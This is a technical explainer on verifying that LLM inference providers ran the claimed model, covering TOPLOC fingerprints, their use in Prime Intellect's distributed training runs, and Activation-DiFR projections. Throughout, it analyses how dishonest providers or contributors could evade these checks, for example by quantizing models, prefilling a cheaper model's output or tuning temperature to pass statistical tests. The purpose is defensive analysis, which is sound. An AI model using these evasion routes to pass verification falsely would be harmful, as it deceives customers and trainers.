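The provider stores the modulus 11 and the numbers 4, 6 and 8, which are the coefficients of *P*(*x*) = 4 + 6*x* + 8*x*². A verifier that also finds a large entry at position 5 computes *P*(5) = 234 and divides by 11. The remainder is 3, which matches the provider's value at that position. The remainders for *P*(1) = 18 and *P*(9) = 706 are 7 and 2, which also match the provider's values.

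Suppose the verifier's three largest entries are at positions 5, 12 and 14. Position 14 leaves a remainder of 3, and *P*(3) = 94 leaves a remainder of 6. The 6 is unrelated to the activation at position 14, because the provider did not use that entry to build the polynomial. An entry that only one side includes in its top set will therefore almost always appear as a mismatch.

The verifier evaluates the polynomial at its own positions and compares the results with its own activations. It cannot compare coefficients directly, because a small change in one value alters all of them. If the entry at position 12 had the value 8 instead of 7, the polynomial would be 3 + 9*x* + 7*x*². Evaluating it at the three remainders would still return 3 and 2 for the unchanged entries, and would return 8 for the changed one.

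The real scheme does the same with 128 points. It reads the 16 bits of each bf16 activation as a whole number, so an activation of 200 becomes 17,224. In the documentation's example for the software library that Ong and colleagues released, every proof begins with the two bytes for the modulus 65,497. This modulus is prime, which guarantees that the equations have a solution. Finite bf16 values convert to whole numbers no greater than 65,407, so reducing them modulo 65,497 leaves them unchanged.

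A modulus of 65,536 would work badly because each token has 4,096 entries, which puts the same entry sixteen tokens later exactly 65,536 positions further on. The two positions would have the same remainder, so they would collide whenever both entries were large. Some collisions will happen even with 65,497. If the remainders were random, two of the 128 would match in about 12% of blocks, and the provider would have to try another modulus.

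The storage needed for one block is

128 coefficients × 2 bytes + 2 bytes for the modulus = 258 bytes,

or about 8 bytes per token. The raw activations take 32 × 4,096 × 2 = 262,144 bytes, about a thousand times as much. Most of the saving comes from throwing away all but 128 of the 131,072 values, since even the plain list of positions and values would be 341 times smaller than the raw data. The polynomial contributes the remaining factor of three. For the 100,000 sequences that would fill 6.7 terabytes, the fingerprints take about 3.3 gigabytes.

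The extra computation is also small. Finding the polynomial takes on the order of 128² (about 16,000) multiplications, and picking the largest entries takes one pass through the block. By comparison, generating 32 tokens with an 8-billion-weight model takes about 500 billion operations.

### Checking the fingerprint

After its prefill pass, the verifier finds the 128 largest entries in its own version of each block. For each entry, it evaluates the provider's polynomial at the position's remainder and splits the result into exponent and mantissa. It counts a mismatch if the exponent differs from its own, and otherwise records the absolute difference between the mantissas. It rejects the fingerprint if the number of exponent mismatches, the mean mantissa difference or the median mantissa difference exceeds its limit.

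For bf16, the ICML version of Ong and colleagues' paper allows up to 38 exponent mismatches out of 128, a mean mantissa difference of 10 and a median of 8. For fp32, a 32-bit format with 23 mantissa bits, the limits are 8 mismatches, a mean of 256 and a median of 128. The first preprint has the same mantissa limits but sets the exponent limits at 90 for bf16 and 120 for fp32. These were evidently minimum numbers of matches, since 128 − 90 = 38 and 128 − 120 = 8, but the preprint's algorithm counts mismatches. A literal implementation would accept a bf16 fingerprint with 90 of its 128 exponents wrong.

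A made-up polynomial has no realistic chance of passing. Each of its exponent codes has about a 1 in 256 chance of matching the verifier's, so it would average half a match in 128 comparisons, and it needs 90 matches to pass.

The limits are loose enough to let small errors pass. A mean difference of 10 mantissa steps corresponds to an average error of roughly 4 to 8% in the activations. The library's documentation gives an example in which every activation is multiplied by 1.01 before the check. The example uses four entries per fingerprint instead of 128. All the exponents still match, and the mean mantissa difference is between 1 and 2. By the same arithmetic, a provider whose activations were all 3% too large would also pass, with a mean difference of about 5 or 6 steps and a few exponent mismatches.

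### How far honest runs differ

Ong and colleagues tested whether honest providers pass when their equipment differs from the verifier's. They used prompts from UltraChat, a collection of 1.4 million dialogues, and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B, and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion weights. In every test, the provider generated text one token at a time and the verifier used prefill.

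The hardware test used 400 prompts and generated 512 tokens for each, giving 16 fingerprints per reply and one more for the prompt. The models ran on one Nvidia A100 (a data-centre chip), one Nvidia 4090 (a consumer graphics card) and a pair of 4090s. The pair used tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices between chips and so changes the order of the additions. Each of the three set-ups generated replies and checked the replies of all three. Every fingerprint passed in all nine combinations.

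In a second test, Ong and colleagues varied the attention software. They tried all nine pairings of FlashAttention 2, PyTorch's standard routine and FlexAttention, and everything passed again.

The table shows the worst results from these tests next to the limits. It also includes the fp32 tests, where mantissa differences are measured in much finer steps.

| | Exponent mismatches out of 128 | Mean mantissa difference | Median mantissa difference |
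|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit for bf16** | 38 | 10 | 8 |
| Worst honest run, varying chips | 20 | 6.30 | 4 |
| Worst honest run, varying attention routines | 28 | 4.64 | 3 |
| **Limit for fp32** | 8 | 256 | 128 |
| Worst honest fp32 run | 1 | 180.38 | 48 |
| Closest bf16 run passed off as fp32 | 0 | 27,892 | 21,683 |

The worst case for attention routines occurred when FlashAttention both generated and checked the text, so a difference in software did not cause it. FlexAttention did equally badly at checking FlashAttention's output. In both pairings, the two sides' top sets shared as few as 103 of 128 entries, and as few as 100 exponents matched. If both figures come from the same fingerprint, 25 of its 28 mismatches arose because the two sides chose different entries, and only 3 because they computed different exponents for an entry they shared.

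Such disagreements about which entries belong in the top 128 happen at the boundary, where the 128th and 129th largest entries can be nearly equal. Keeping more entries reduces the share that mismatch, because the entries near the boundary are a smaller part of the set. But it also brings in smaller activations, which are more vulnerable to cancellation, and makes the fingerprint longer.

Most honest runs are far from these worst cases. In the experiment with 2,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5% of the top 128 exponents differed, which is less than one per fingerprint on average, compared with a limit of 38. The typical mean mantissa difference was about one step. It grew moderately as the text got longer, but the measurements stop at 2,048 tokens, and reasoning models often give much longer answers.

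### Which deviations the experiments caught

To see whether TOPLOC could tell models apart, Ong and colleagues added Llama 3.1 70B to the three smaller models and had each of the four generate 2,048 tokens for 2,000 prompts. Each model then checked the output of all four. Every reply passed when a model checked its own output, and none passed in the twelve pairings of different models.

The TOPLOC paper also tested three hidden additions to the prompt. One told the model to advertise a vitamin supplement when asked about health, another told it to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, and a third, much shorter, told it to always praise tacos. The verifier ran the claimed prompt without the addition, so its activations came from a different context, and it rejected every reply from all three smaller models. The provider in this test computed its fingerprints with the altered prompt.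 Because a fingerprint cannot prove how a provider chose the tokens, a provider could instead generate a reply with the altered prompt and then compute the fingerprint with the claimed one.

In the last test, which changed the number format, the verifier caught every case in which the provider calculated in bf16 but claimed fp32. Comparing exponents didn't help, since in some cases all 128 matched. The mantissas differed, because bf16 has only 7 mantissa bits and the verifier had to fill in the other 16 with zeros. One bf16 step equals 65,536 fp32 steps, so rounding alone produces differences far above the limit of 256. The smallest mean difference in the test was 109 times the limit.

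In the reverse substitution, a verifier checking for bf16 always accepted replies computed in fp32. A customer has little reason to object to a more accurate calculation than advertised, but passing the test does not show which format the provider used.

### What "100% accuracy" covers

In the ICML abstract, Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detects changes to models, prompts or precision "with 100% accuracy", with no false positives or false negatives in their experiments. They count an accepted fingerprint as a positive, so a false positive is a cheating run that passed and a false negative is an honest run that failed.

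The TOPLOC paper set its limits after examining the error statistics from the attention and number-format tests, which partly explains why honest runs in those tests scored perfectly. The test with four models provides better evidence because it adds 8,000 honest replies, none of which failed. By the 3/*p* rule for samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one reply in 2,700. At that rate, an auditor who made 299 checks and rejected a provider at the first failure would wrongly reject an honest one about 11% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, but establishing that would take more honest replies, on a wider range of equipment.

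The perfect score for dishonest runs covers only large changes to the activations. All twelve model substitutions used a separately trained model. A provider trying to save money or introduce a bias would more likely use a pruned, distilled or fine-tuned version of the advertised model, and Ong and colleagues tested none of these. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* found measurable differences between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, which suggests that heavy fine-tuning would be detectable. Light fine-tuning might go undetected, because TOPLOC's limits let through a uniform error of 3%.

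The number-format test is also easier than the cases that matter most commercially. Few customers expect fp32, since many open models use bf16. Providers have more temptation to advertise bf16 and run the model in 8 or 4 bits. In preliminary experiments, Ong and colleagues report, they could distinguish fp8, an 8-bit floating-point format, from bf16, but only by a small margin. They think reliable detection may be possible only when the provider and verifier use the same chips and the same attention routine. They also suggest that the verifier might need to predict from its own calculation how unstable a particular reply will be, and set the limits for that reply to match. They did not test whether TOPLOC can detect a compressed KV cache.

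Karvonen and colleagues later reported that TOPLOC's single set of limits for all models fails to detect minor deviations such as quantization. They kept TOPLOC's measurements but replaced the limits with classifiers trained on honest and deviating runs of each model. These classifiers could detect 4-bit weights almost perfectly from a few tokens.

An 8-bit KV cache was harder to detect, and the difficulty depended heavily on the hardware. Karvonen and colleagues looked for the smallest number of activations the provider could record per 32 tokens and still reach a given detection score. They scored the classifiers by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation, and counted only settings with less than 1% false alarms. The table converts their results from bytes per token, at one byte per recorded value, to values per 32 tokens.

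| Model | Provider's chip | Verifier's chip | AUC 0.95 | AUC 0.99 | AUC 0.999 | AUC 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | H200 | H200 | 7 | 13 | 20 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | H200 | H200 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | A100 | H200 | 232 | 464 | 1,024 | 1,728 |

A standard TOPLOC fingerprint records 128 values per 32 tokens. When both sides use the same chip, less than a fifth as many values are enough to detect the compressed cache almost perfectly. The comparison is rough, because Karvonen and colleagues took the largest activations from individual tokens instead of from the whole block. Still, it indicates that the largest activations contain the evidence, and that limits loose enough for every model and chip are too loose to detect it. With different chips, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B needs more values than TOPLOC records to reach even the lowest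 score in the table. This supports Ong and colleagues' expectation that detecting small format changes would depend on matching hardware.

Trained classifiers have a cost of their own. The verifier needs examples of the deviation it is looking for, and has to repeat the calibration for each model and perhaps for each type of chip. TOPLOC's fixed limits require none of this, which is a real advantage for a network of unknown machines if the main worry is a provider that runs the wrong model altogether. For a customer worried about 8-bit shortcuts, the calibration is worth the trouble. (Karvonen and colleagues' own fingerprint, based on random projections, achieves the same scores with fewer bytes.)

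Ong and colleagues warn that a customer could search for prompts that make an honest provider fail the check. A prompt that triggers many catastrophic cancellations early in the calculation would cause errors that build up over a long reply until the provider's activations no longer match the verifier's. If failed checks are penalized, a rival could use such prompts to get an honest provider punished. A customer who pays only for verified replies could use them to avoid paying.

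Nobody in these experiments searched for such prompts, so it is unclear how hard they are to find. Ordinary dialogue produced an honest run with 28 of the 38 permitted mismatches, which leaves honest providers little margin against a deliberate attack. Raising the limits would protect them but let more quantized models through. Instead, a verifier could investigate each failure before penalising anyone. It would feed the disputed reply through its own machine one token at a time and check the resulting fingerprint against its own prefill pass. If this run also fails, the prompt probably caused the failure. Running token by token is slower than prefill, but the verifier needs to do it only for replies that fail.

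## TOPLOC in distributed training by Prime Intellect

In 2025 Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when it trained a model partly on strangers' computers. The technical report *INTELLECT-2* describes the run, which used reinforcement learning to improve QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, here in mathematics and programming. A program grades them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch.

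Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as adjusting the weights. Machines can write answers without communicating with each other, so Prime Intellect had outside contributors' machines do this and adjusted the weights on its own cluster.

### Who generated and who checked

Anyone could join the INTELLECT-2 training run without permission. Prime Intellect's launch post said that a machine with four Nvidia 3090s, a consumer graphics card, was enough. Each contributor's machine downloaded the latest weights, generated answers in bf16, made TOPLOC fingerprints for every answer and uploaded the results as a file. Each upload caused a validator, a machine that Prime Intellect trusted, to check the fingerprints. The training cluster used only files that passed.

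If a file failed, Prime Intellect removed the contributor from the pool and "slashed" it, which in blockchain networks means taking away a deposit or earnings. The technical report does not give the size of the penalty. A corrupted download could have made an honest contributor fail, so each machine hashed its copy of the weights and discarded the copy if the hash did not match the trainer's.

The checks added little overhead. Computing the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%, because the CPU did this work while the GPUs kept generating. Validators reran only a random subset of the answers and typically finished within a minute. By comparison, sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, and in the experiment with shorter answers the first file arrived about 10 minutes after that.

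Contributors uploaded their files before the validators chose what to rerun, so they could not tailor their answers to the sample. But a trainer uses the data almost immediately, and catching a cheat later does not undo the training. Suppose a contributor falsifies 1% of its answers and a validator reruns 50 of them with a perfect test. The validator has about a 39% chance of catching the contributor, and otherwise the false answers go into the training data. Evicting cheats limits the damage, because a contributor that keeps cheating will probably be removed before long.

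The technical report does not give the share of answers that validators reran or the number of files they rejected. The run also used TOPLOC on longer answers than its published tests had covered. The longest replies in those tests had 2,048 tokens, while in the main experiment the model was asked for answers of up to 10,000. An answer of that length has more than 300 fingerprints, and each one is another chance for an honest machine to fail the check.

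### Consistent activations and honest generation

A fingerprint shows that a set of activations matches a text under the claimed model, but not that the model generated the text. A language model produces activations for any text it is given, whether or not it wrote that text. The validator relies on this when it uses prefill to recompute the activations for tokens it did not generate.

Karvonen and colleagues write that all methods that compare a model's internal states prove "reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". Ong and colleagues likewise acknowledge that TOPLOC does not check how the provider picked its tokens. TOPLOC's evidence covers the computation only up to the last hidden state, and sampling happens after that.

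### Checks on endings, probabilities and prompts

Prime Intellect knew about the gap and added several checks to the run. One check guarded against contributors cutting answers short to save compute. The validator accepted an answer only if it reached the maximum length or ended with a stop token that the model gave a probability above 0.1.

This rule catches an answer that breaks off in the middle of a calculation, where the model would almost never stop, but it misses a contributor that stops at a plausible point, such as after a first solution, when the model would usually have gone on to check its work. The rule can also reject honest answers. Where the model gives stopping a 5% chance, an honest machine will stop one time in twenty, and the validator will reject the answer each time. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) reports honest answers to instruction-following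 tasks in which the final stop token had a probability as low as 0.00000066, and concludes that a probability floor would reject honest work. INTELLECT-2 used only mathematics and programming problems, where such endings may be rarer.

A second check looked at the probability that the claimed model gave to every chosen token. Honest sampling picks tokens in proportion to their probability, so it seldom picks very unlikely ones. In an honest answer, most chosen tokens have a probability near 1, with fewer and fewer towards 0. If a smaller model wrote the text and the contributor used the large model only to make the fingerprints, a second cluster appears near 0, because the smaller model picked some tokens that the large model would hardly ever have chosen.

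The technical report does not specify how large this second cluster had to be for the validator to reject a file, or how often the check made mistakes. The check should work best when the substitute is much worse than the claimed model, because a close copy rarely picks a token to which the claimed model gives a very low probability. The pattern expected from honest inference also depends on the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a list of consecutive numbers is far more predictable than a list of random ones, even if the model sampled both correctly, so any threshold must allow for such differences.

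Karvonen and colleagues tested a related measure, cross-entropy, which averages the negative logarithm of these probabilities. Given enough tokens, it could detect many deviations, but detection fell almost to chance when they adjusted a quantized model's temperature so that its average cross-entropy matched that of honest inference. The INTELLECT-2 check uses the shape of the distribution as well as its average, so it may be harder to evade this way, but the technical report includes no test of this.

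The validators also checked that contributors had worked on the right problems. A contributor free to choose might have picked easy problems or ones it had already answered. Instead, each machine drew its problems with a random seed computed as

seed = node address × training step + number of submissions so far in that step.

A machine with the address 1,000 (real addresses are much longer) that had already submitted two files in step 7 would use the seed 7,002. The validator repeated the draw and compared the problems. This determines which problems a contributor answers, but not which of its answers it submits. If a contributor discarded some answers, each one it submitted could still be a genuine output of the model, but together they would no longer be a fair sample.

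Finally, the validators checked that each file had the right format and that reported numbers, such as rewards, fell within set bounds. The contributors' own machines ran the grading programs, which gave a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0 before an adjustment for length. A bounds check can catch a reward of 1,000 but not a 1 given to a wrong answer. The technical report does not mention validators regrading answers. For mathematics problems, regrading a sample would have been easy, since it only requires comparing the final answer with the known solution.

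### What a trainer needs and what a customer fears

The gap is less serious than it appears for a customer who fears being served a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the forward pass, which computes the logits from the text, makes up nearly all the cost of inference, so it is where a provider has most reason to cheat. To make valid fingerprints for text from a degraded model, the provider would also have to run the correct model, which they write would cost as much as the provider had hoped to save.

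That is too strong, because the provider could run the correct model over the degraded model's output in prefill. On a busy service, where prefill is 3 to 5 times cheaper than decode, this extra pass would add 20 to 33% of the cost of honest generation and cancel much of the saving from the degraded model. On a machine that handles one or two requests at a time, prefill can be 100 times cheaper, so the extra pass would add only about 1%. Fingerprints alone therefore deter large commercial providers better than the small contributors that INTELLECT-2 invited, which explains why the run needed a check on token probabilities. In both cases the provider needs enough memory for the full model. Fingerprints give little protection to a customer who worries about slanted text rather than a cheap model.

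A trainer has a further problem, because the text itself is the product. Reinforcement learning assumes that the answers are a fair sample from the model in training. Fanucci and El Hassani explain what happens if they are not. Let *p*ᵥ be the probability that the trainer's model gives to token *v*, and *q*ᵥ the probability that the contributor's machine gives to it. Training on a chosen token *y* raises the logit of *y* and lowers the others, in proportion to

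1 − *p*ᵥ for *v* = *y*, and −*p*ᵥ for every other token.

Suppose that the rest of the answer will earn the same above-average reward whichever token comes next. The trainer then has nothing to learn at this position, and the changes should cancel out on average. But the contributor picks token *v* a share *q*ᵥ of the time, so the average change in its logit is proportional to

*q*ᵥ(1 − *p*ᵥ) + (1 − *q*ᵥ)(−*p*ᵥ) = *q*ᵥ − *p*ᵥ.

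If the trainer's model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the contributor's machine gives them 0.7 and 0.3, training pushes the first logit up and the second down by equal amounts. The trainer's model drifts towards the contributor's, even though the reward favours neither token. Different rounding, an 8-bit format or slightly outdated weights are enough to cause this, even if nobody cheats.

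Fanucci and El Hassani measured the effect by training a model with 2 billion weights on school mathematics problems. They deliberately made the mismatch large by adding noise to the sampler's weights and letting them lag four steps behind. Without a correction, both runs at the higher learning rate collapsed, at steps 41 and 44, and a longer run at a lower rate collapsed at step 184. With an ordinary 8-bit sampler that also lagged four steps, uncorrected training ran for all 120 steps without collapsing and earned slightly more reward than the corrected version. A modest mismatch may therefore do no harm in a short run, although uncorrected training also looked better at first in the runs with the large mismatch, before collapsing.

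By design, INTELLECT-2's contributors used weights at least two training steps behind the trainer's, because distributing new ones took time. In an earlier trial with a model of 1.5 billion weights, Prime Intellect found that a delay of up to four steps did not slow learning. Prime Intellect could plan for this delay, but not for whatever distortion an unknown contributor might introduce.

One common correction weights each token by *p*/*q*, which requires the trainer to know *q*. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) use such a correction in *INTELLECT-3* and drop tokens whose ratio falls outside 0.5 to 5. They could trust *q* because it came from their own machines. Fanucci and El Hassani note that on an open network, contributors would report *q* themselves, and a false value would change how much their tokens counted in training.

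### Later runs

Prime Intellect's next large public project after INTELLECT-2 produced a dataset of worked answers. The launch post, *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), introduces a second version of TOPLOC. The largest model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, did not fit on most contributors' machines, so each machine in a group ran some of the layers and passed the activations to the next. The validator accepted the whole group's work if the final result passed the check. Otherwise, it replayed the calculation stage by stage and penalised the first machine that had produced a wrong result.

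Version 2 also checks how tokens were sampled. Prime Intellect said the original could not detect arbitrary text fed through the model, or speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one. Version 2 makes the random numbers used to choose each token reproducible, so the validator can work out which token the machine should have chosen. Token-DiFR does the same.

Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) gives results from three days in which 1,253 GPUs produced four million answers. Checking a proof took a median of one twenty-fifth of the compute needed to redo the inference, averaged across the models. This is within the wide range of earlier estimates.

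Prime Intellect also reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, from 37 penalties. It divided 37 by four million, which counts every penalty as a false alarm, but did not explain in the post how it knew that those contributors were honest. If validators checked every answer and each penalty concerned one answer, at most about one in 108,000 honest answers failed. The 8,000 honest replies in the TOPLOC paper are far too few to establish a rate that low. But if validators checked only a tenth of the answers, the rate per check would be ten times higher. Prime Intellect does not say in the post how many dishonest answers got through.

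In June 2025 Prime Intellect promised to publish a paper on the sampling check within a couple of weeks, but in July the paper was still "coming soon". As of May 2026, the documentation for version 0.1.6 of Ong and colleagues' public library explains how to make and verify activation fingerprints but does not describe a sampling check.

Prime Intellect had said its next step would be another distributed training run, but it instead trained INTELLECT-3, a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion weights, on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Senghaas and colleagues do not list TOPLOC among the components they used, and there was little need for it without outside contributors.

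Reliquary, a separate project on the Bittensor blockchain network, returned to open training in October 2026. Fanucci and El Hassani report that 161 contributor accounts supplied 15.75 billion tokens over 11 days to train a model with 9 billion weights. Reliquary used TOPLOC as an additional check in tests of the model's progress, up to checkpoint 140 of 158. It relied on reproducible random draws alone for the training data, and paid contributors only for tokens that matched the trainer's own choice. Its checks on individual answers excluded 1.46% of answers over the first 131 steps. Early in the run, they stopped a broken or dishonest contributor whose match rate on some answers was as low as 58%.

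Reliquary deliberately accepted contributors that stored the weights in 8 bits, although a customer who had paid for a 16-bit model would consider that substitution cheating. These contributors lost pay for each mismatched token, and the trainer used its own choice of token as the training target instead.

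## Activation-DiFR: a fingerprint made by random projection

TOPLOC's fixed limits are not sensitive enough for a customer to detect that a provider is running an 8-bit version of the 16-bit model they paid for. Karvonen and colleagues proposed a more sensitive comparison, Activation-DiFR, in November 2025. As in TOPLOC, the provider saves a fingerprint of its activations while generating, and the verifier recomputes the activations with prefill. The provider makes the fingerprint by combining all the activations into a few numbers using random weights, rather than picking out the largest ones as in TOPLOC.

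Before the run, the provider and the verifier agree on a seed, which both use to generate the same matrix *P* with *k* rows and *D* columns. *D* is the length of the hidden state, 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, and *k* is small (the experiments used 1 to 64). Each row is a random direction, given as a list of *D* numbers whose squares add up to 1. The rows are perpendicular to one another, so each measures a different component of the hidden state.

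At a token position where its hidden state is *a*, the provider computes and stores

*f* = *Pa*.

This fingerprint has *k* numbers, each a weighted sum of all *D* activations. The verifier gets its own hidden state *â* from prefill, computes *f̂* = *Pâ*, and takes the Euclidean distance

*d* = √[ (*f*₁ − *f̂*₁)² + … + (*f*ₖ − *f̂*ₖ)² ].

Benign noise keeps *d* above zero even when the provider is honest. The verifier therefore averages the distances over several tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

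The shared seed determines only the projection, so the scheme works even if the provider won't reveal the seed it used to choose tokens. However, the provider has to modify its server to record the fingerprints. With *k* = 8, the extra arithmetic takes about 65,000 operations per token, compared with some 16 billion to generate the token with an 8-billion-weight model.

### A projection from four numbers to two

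Suppose that the hidden state has only four entries and that the seed produces the two rows

½(1, −1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, 1).

The provider's hidden state is (8, 2, −2, 4). The two numbers in its fingerprint are ½(8 − 2 − 2 + 4) = 4 and ½(8 + 2 + 2 + 4) = 8. The verifier's hidden state is (5, 1, −2, 4), which gives 3 and 6. The fingerprints differ by 1 and 2, so the distance between them is √5, or about 2.24.

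The full hidden states differ by (3, 1, 0, 0), a distance of √10, or about 3.16. The projected distance is shorter because the projection keeps only two of the four directions. Multiplying it by √(*D*/*k*) = √2 gives the true distance. Activation-DiFR leaves out this correction, which would stretch honest and deviating distances by the same factor.

The perfect agreement here is partly luck. Two more directions, ½(1, 1, 1, −1) and ½(−1, 1, 1, 1), complete a set of four perpendicular ones. The difference between the hidden states has components 1, 2, 2 and −1 along these directions, and their squares add up to 10, the squared distance between the hidden states. Of the six ways to choose two directions, four give the right distance after correction, one gives 2 and one gives 4. Projecting onto only one of the four directions gives a corrected distance of 2 or 4, which is never exactly right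 but still shows that the hidden states differ.

### Why distances survive the reduction

William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that random projections nearly preserve distances in spaces of any dimension. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, gives a version of their lemma for a single vector. For any tolerance ε and failure probability δ between 0 and 1, there is a way to draw a random linear map *g* from *D* numbers to *k* numbers so that any given vector *x* satisfies

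| ‖*g*(*x*)‖² − ‖*x*‖² | ≤ ε‖*x*‖²

with probability at least 1 − δ, where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and *k* is of the order of log(1/δ)/ε². The original proof used the first *k* rows of a random orthogonal matrix, multiplied by √(*D*/*k*), as in the example. The lemma covers distances too because the map is linear: *Pa* − *Pâ* equals *P*(*a* − *â*), so the distance between two fingerprints is the projected length of the difference between the hidden states.

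Random projection preserves squared lengths on average, after rescaling, because of a symmetry. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that projecting a fixed vector onto random directions is equivalent to projecting a randomly pointing vector onto fixed ones. We can therefore take a vector of length 1 that points in a random direction and keep the first *k* of its *D* coordinates. The squares of all *D* coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/*D*. The *k* squares we keep add up to *k*/*D* on average, and multiplying their sum by *D*/*k* recovers the original squared length on average.

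The formula for *k* does not contain *D*, so a model with a longer hidden state does not need a longer fingerprint. The projection also doesn't depend on the data, so the two sides can fix it before anyone writes a prompt.

But the lemma promises little at the sizes that Karvonen and colleagues use. Rojo and Nguyen (2010), in *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma*, start from a standard result that *n* points keep all their mutual distances within a factor of 1 ± ε if

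*k* ≥ 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³).

For 1,000 points and a tolerance of 50%, this requires 332 numbers per point. A tolerance of 10% requires 5,921, more than the hidden state contains. Rojo and Nguyen lower the requirement by 13 to 30%, but it remains far above 64.

With so few numbers, a single distance is only a rough estimate. The squared distance varies from one random projection to another by about √(2/*k*) of its average, or 50% for *k* = 8. This is accurate enough for the verifier, which only has to tell larger differences from smaller ones and averages over many tokens. Averaging helps if the differences point in varying directions from token to token. If a deviation always pushed the hidden state in the same direction, an unlucky projection could understate it every time. Changing the seed for each reply would guard against that.

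### What the fingerprints cost

The provider can save space by lowering *k* or by fingerprinting fewer tokens. Karvonen and colleagues divide the output into windows of 32 tokens and record *k* numbers for *B* of the tokens in each. Counting one byte per number, the cost is

*kB* / 32 bytes per token.

For example, storing four numbers for each of three tokens takes 12 bytes per window, or 0.375 bytes per token. The tested settings range from 1 to 2,048 bytes per window. Storing the numbers in bf16 would double these sizes.

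The DiFR paper compared Activation-DiFR with TOPLOC on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 UltraChat prompts with up to 512 tokens. The deviating provider stored its KV cache in fp8 instead of bf16. For both schemes, the paper tested seven values of *k* with every *B* from 1 to 32 to find the combination that reached a given AUC with the fewest bytes per token, counting only false positive rates below 1%. The table gives the results for two of the models, with both the provider and the verifier using H200 chips.

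| AUC target | Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR | Llama 3.1 8B, TOPLOC | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Activation-DiFR | Qwen3-30B-A3B, TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.156 | 0.312 |
| 0.99 | 0.219 | 0.406 | 0.219 | 0.438 |
| 0.999 | 0.312 | 0.625 | 0.281 | 0.562 |
| 0.9999 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 |

Activation-DiFR needs 43 to 50% fewer bytes in these tests. (The abstract gives a range of 25 to 75%, which covers more settings, including some with different GPUs on the two sides.)

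In one of the smallest settings, Activation-DiFR detected the compressed cache with an AUC of 0.99 using 0.219 bytes per token, or 7 bytes per window. Those 7 bytes must be one number from each of seven tokens, because every *k* above 1 was even and could not produce an odd total. Each number is a weighted sum along a single random direction. When bytes are limited, adding another token evidently helps more than adding another direction on the same token.

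The difference in size hardly matters in practice, because both fingerprints are small compared with the reply, which takes about four bytes per token of English text. Sensitivity is a better basis for choosing between the schemes.

### Detection from a handful of tokens

Karvonen and colleagues also measured how many tokens Activation-DiFR needs when storage is unlimited. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models.

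| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, AUC at 1% FPR | fp8 KV cache, AUC | fp8 KV cache, AUC at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9911 | 0.6658 | 0.9206 | 0.5115 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.9854 | 0.9507 | 0.5706 |
| 4 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9836 | 0.6999 |
| 8 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9982 | 0.9294 |
| 16 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9984 |

A test that catches nothing has an AUC at 1% FPR of about 0.5. Doubling a test's AUC and subtracting 1 therefore gives roughly the share of deviating batches it catches, averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. For 4-bit weights, that share is a third with one token and 97% with two. For the 8-bit cache, it is 2% with one token, 40% with four and 86% with eight.

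The first abstract's claim of an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens is correct for 4-bit weights, but AUC is the more flattering measure. In the revised abstract for ICML 2026, Karvonen and colleagues write more broadly that the scheme can detect "misconfigurations with as few as 2 output tokens", although two tokens are not enough to detect the 8-bit cache.

Plain AUC can mislead in another way. From a single token, Activation-DiFR had an AUC of 0.85 both for a wrong sampling seed and for a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. Neither change affects the forward pass on a given text, so the fingerprint should not reveal them. The likely cause is an artefact that Karvonen and colleagues describe. Their honest runs came from several types of set-up and each deviating run from only one, so a classifier can partly learn to recognise the hardware. At 1% FPR both scores drop to 0.51, which is hardly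 better than guessing.

The tokens in each batch were also drawn at random from the whole dataset rather than from one reply. If some honest replies have high errors throughout, two tokens from the same reply provide less evidence than two from different replies. Still, an ordinary reply has hundreds of tokens, many more than the 16 that were enough here. A verifier that can judge each reply separately can also better detect a provider that degrades only some of its replies, because a pooled test would mix those replies with honest ones and dilute the evidence.

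### Graded distances and the fairness of the comparison

TOPLOC's limits reduce each fingerprint to a pass or a fail. A provider whose activations are all 3% too large passes every time, and the verifier learns no more from a thousand passes than from one. A distance records how far the provider's activations are from the verifier's recomputed values.

Suppose, with invented figures, that distances average 1.0 for honest tokens and 1.3 for tokens computed with a compressed cache, both with a spread of 0.3. If the verifier accepts each token with a distance below 2.0, it accepts nearly all honest tokens but also 99% of the deviating ones. If it instead averages the distances of 36 independent tokens, the spread of the average is 0.05. With a limit of 1.15 on that average, the verifier misjudges about one batch in 700, whether honest or deviating.

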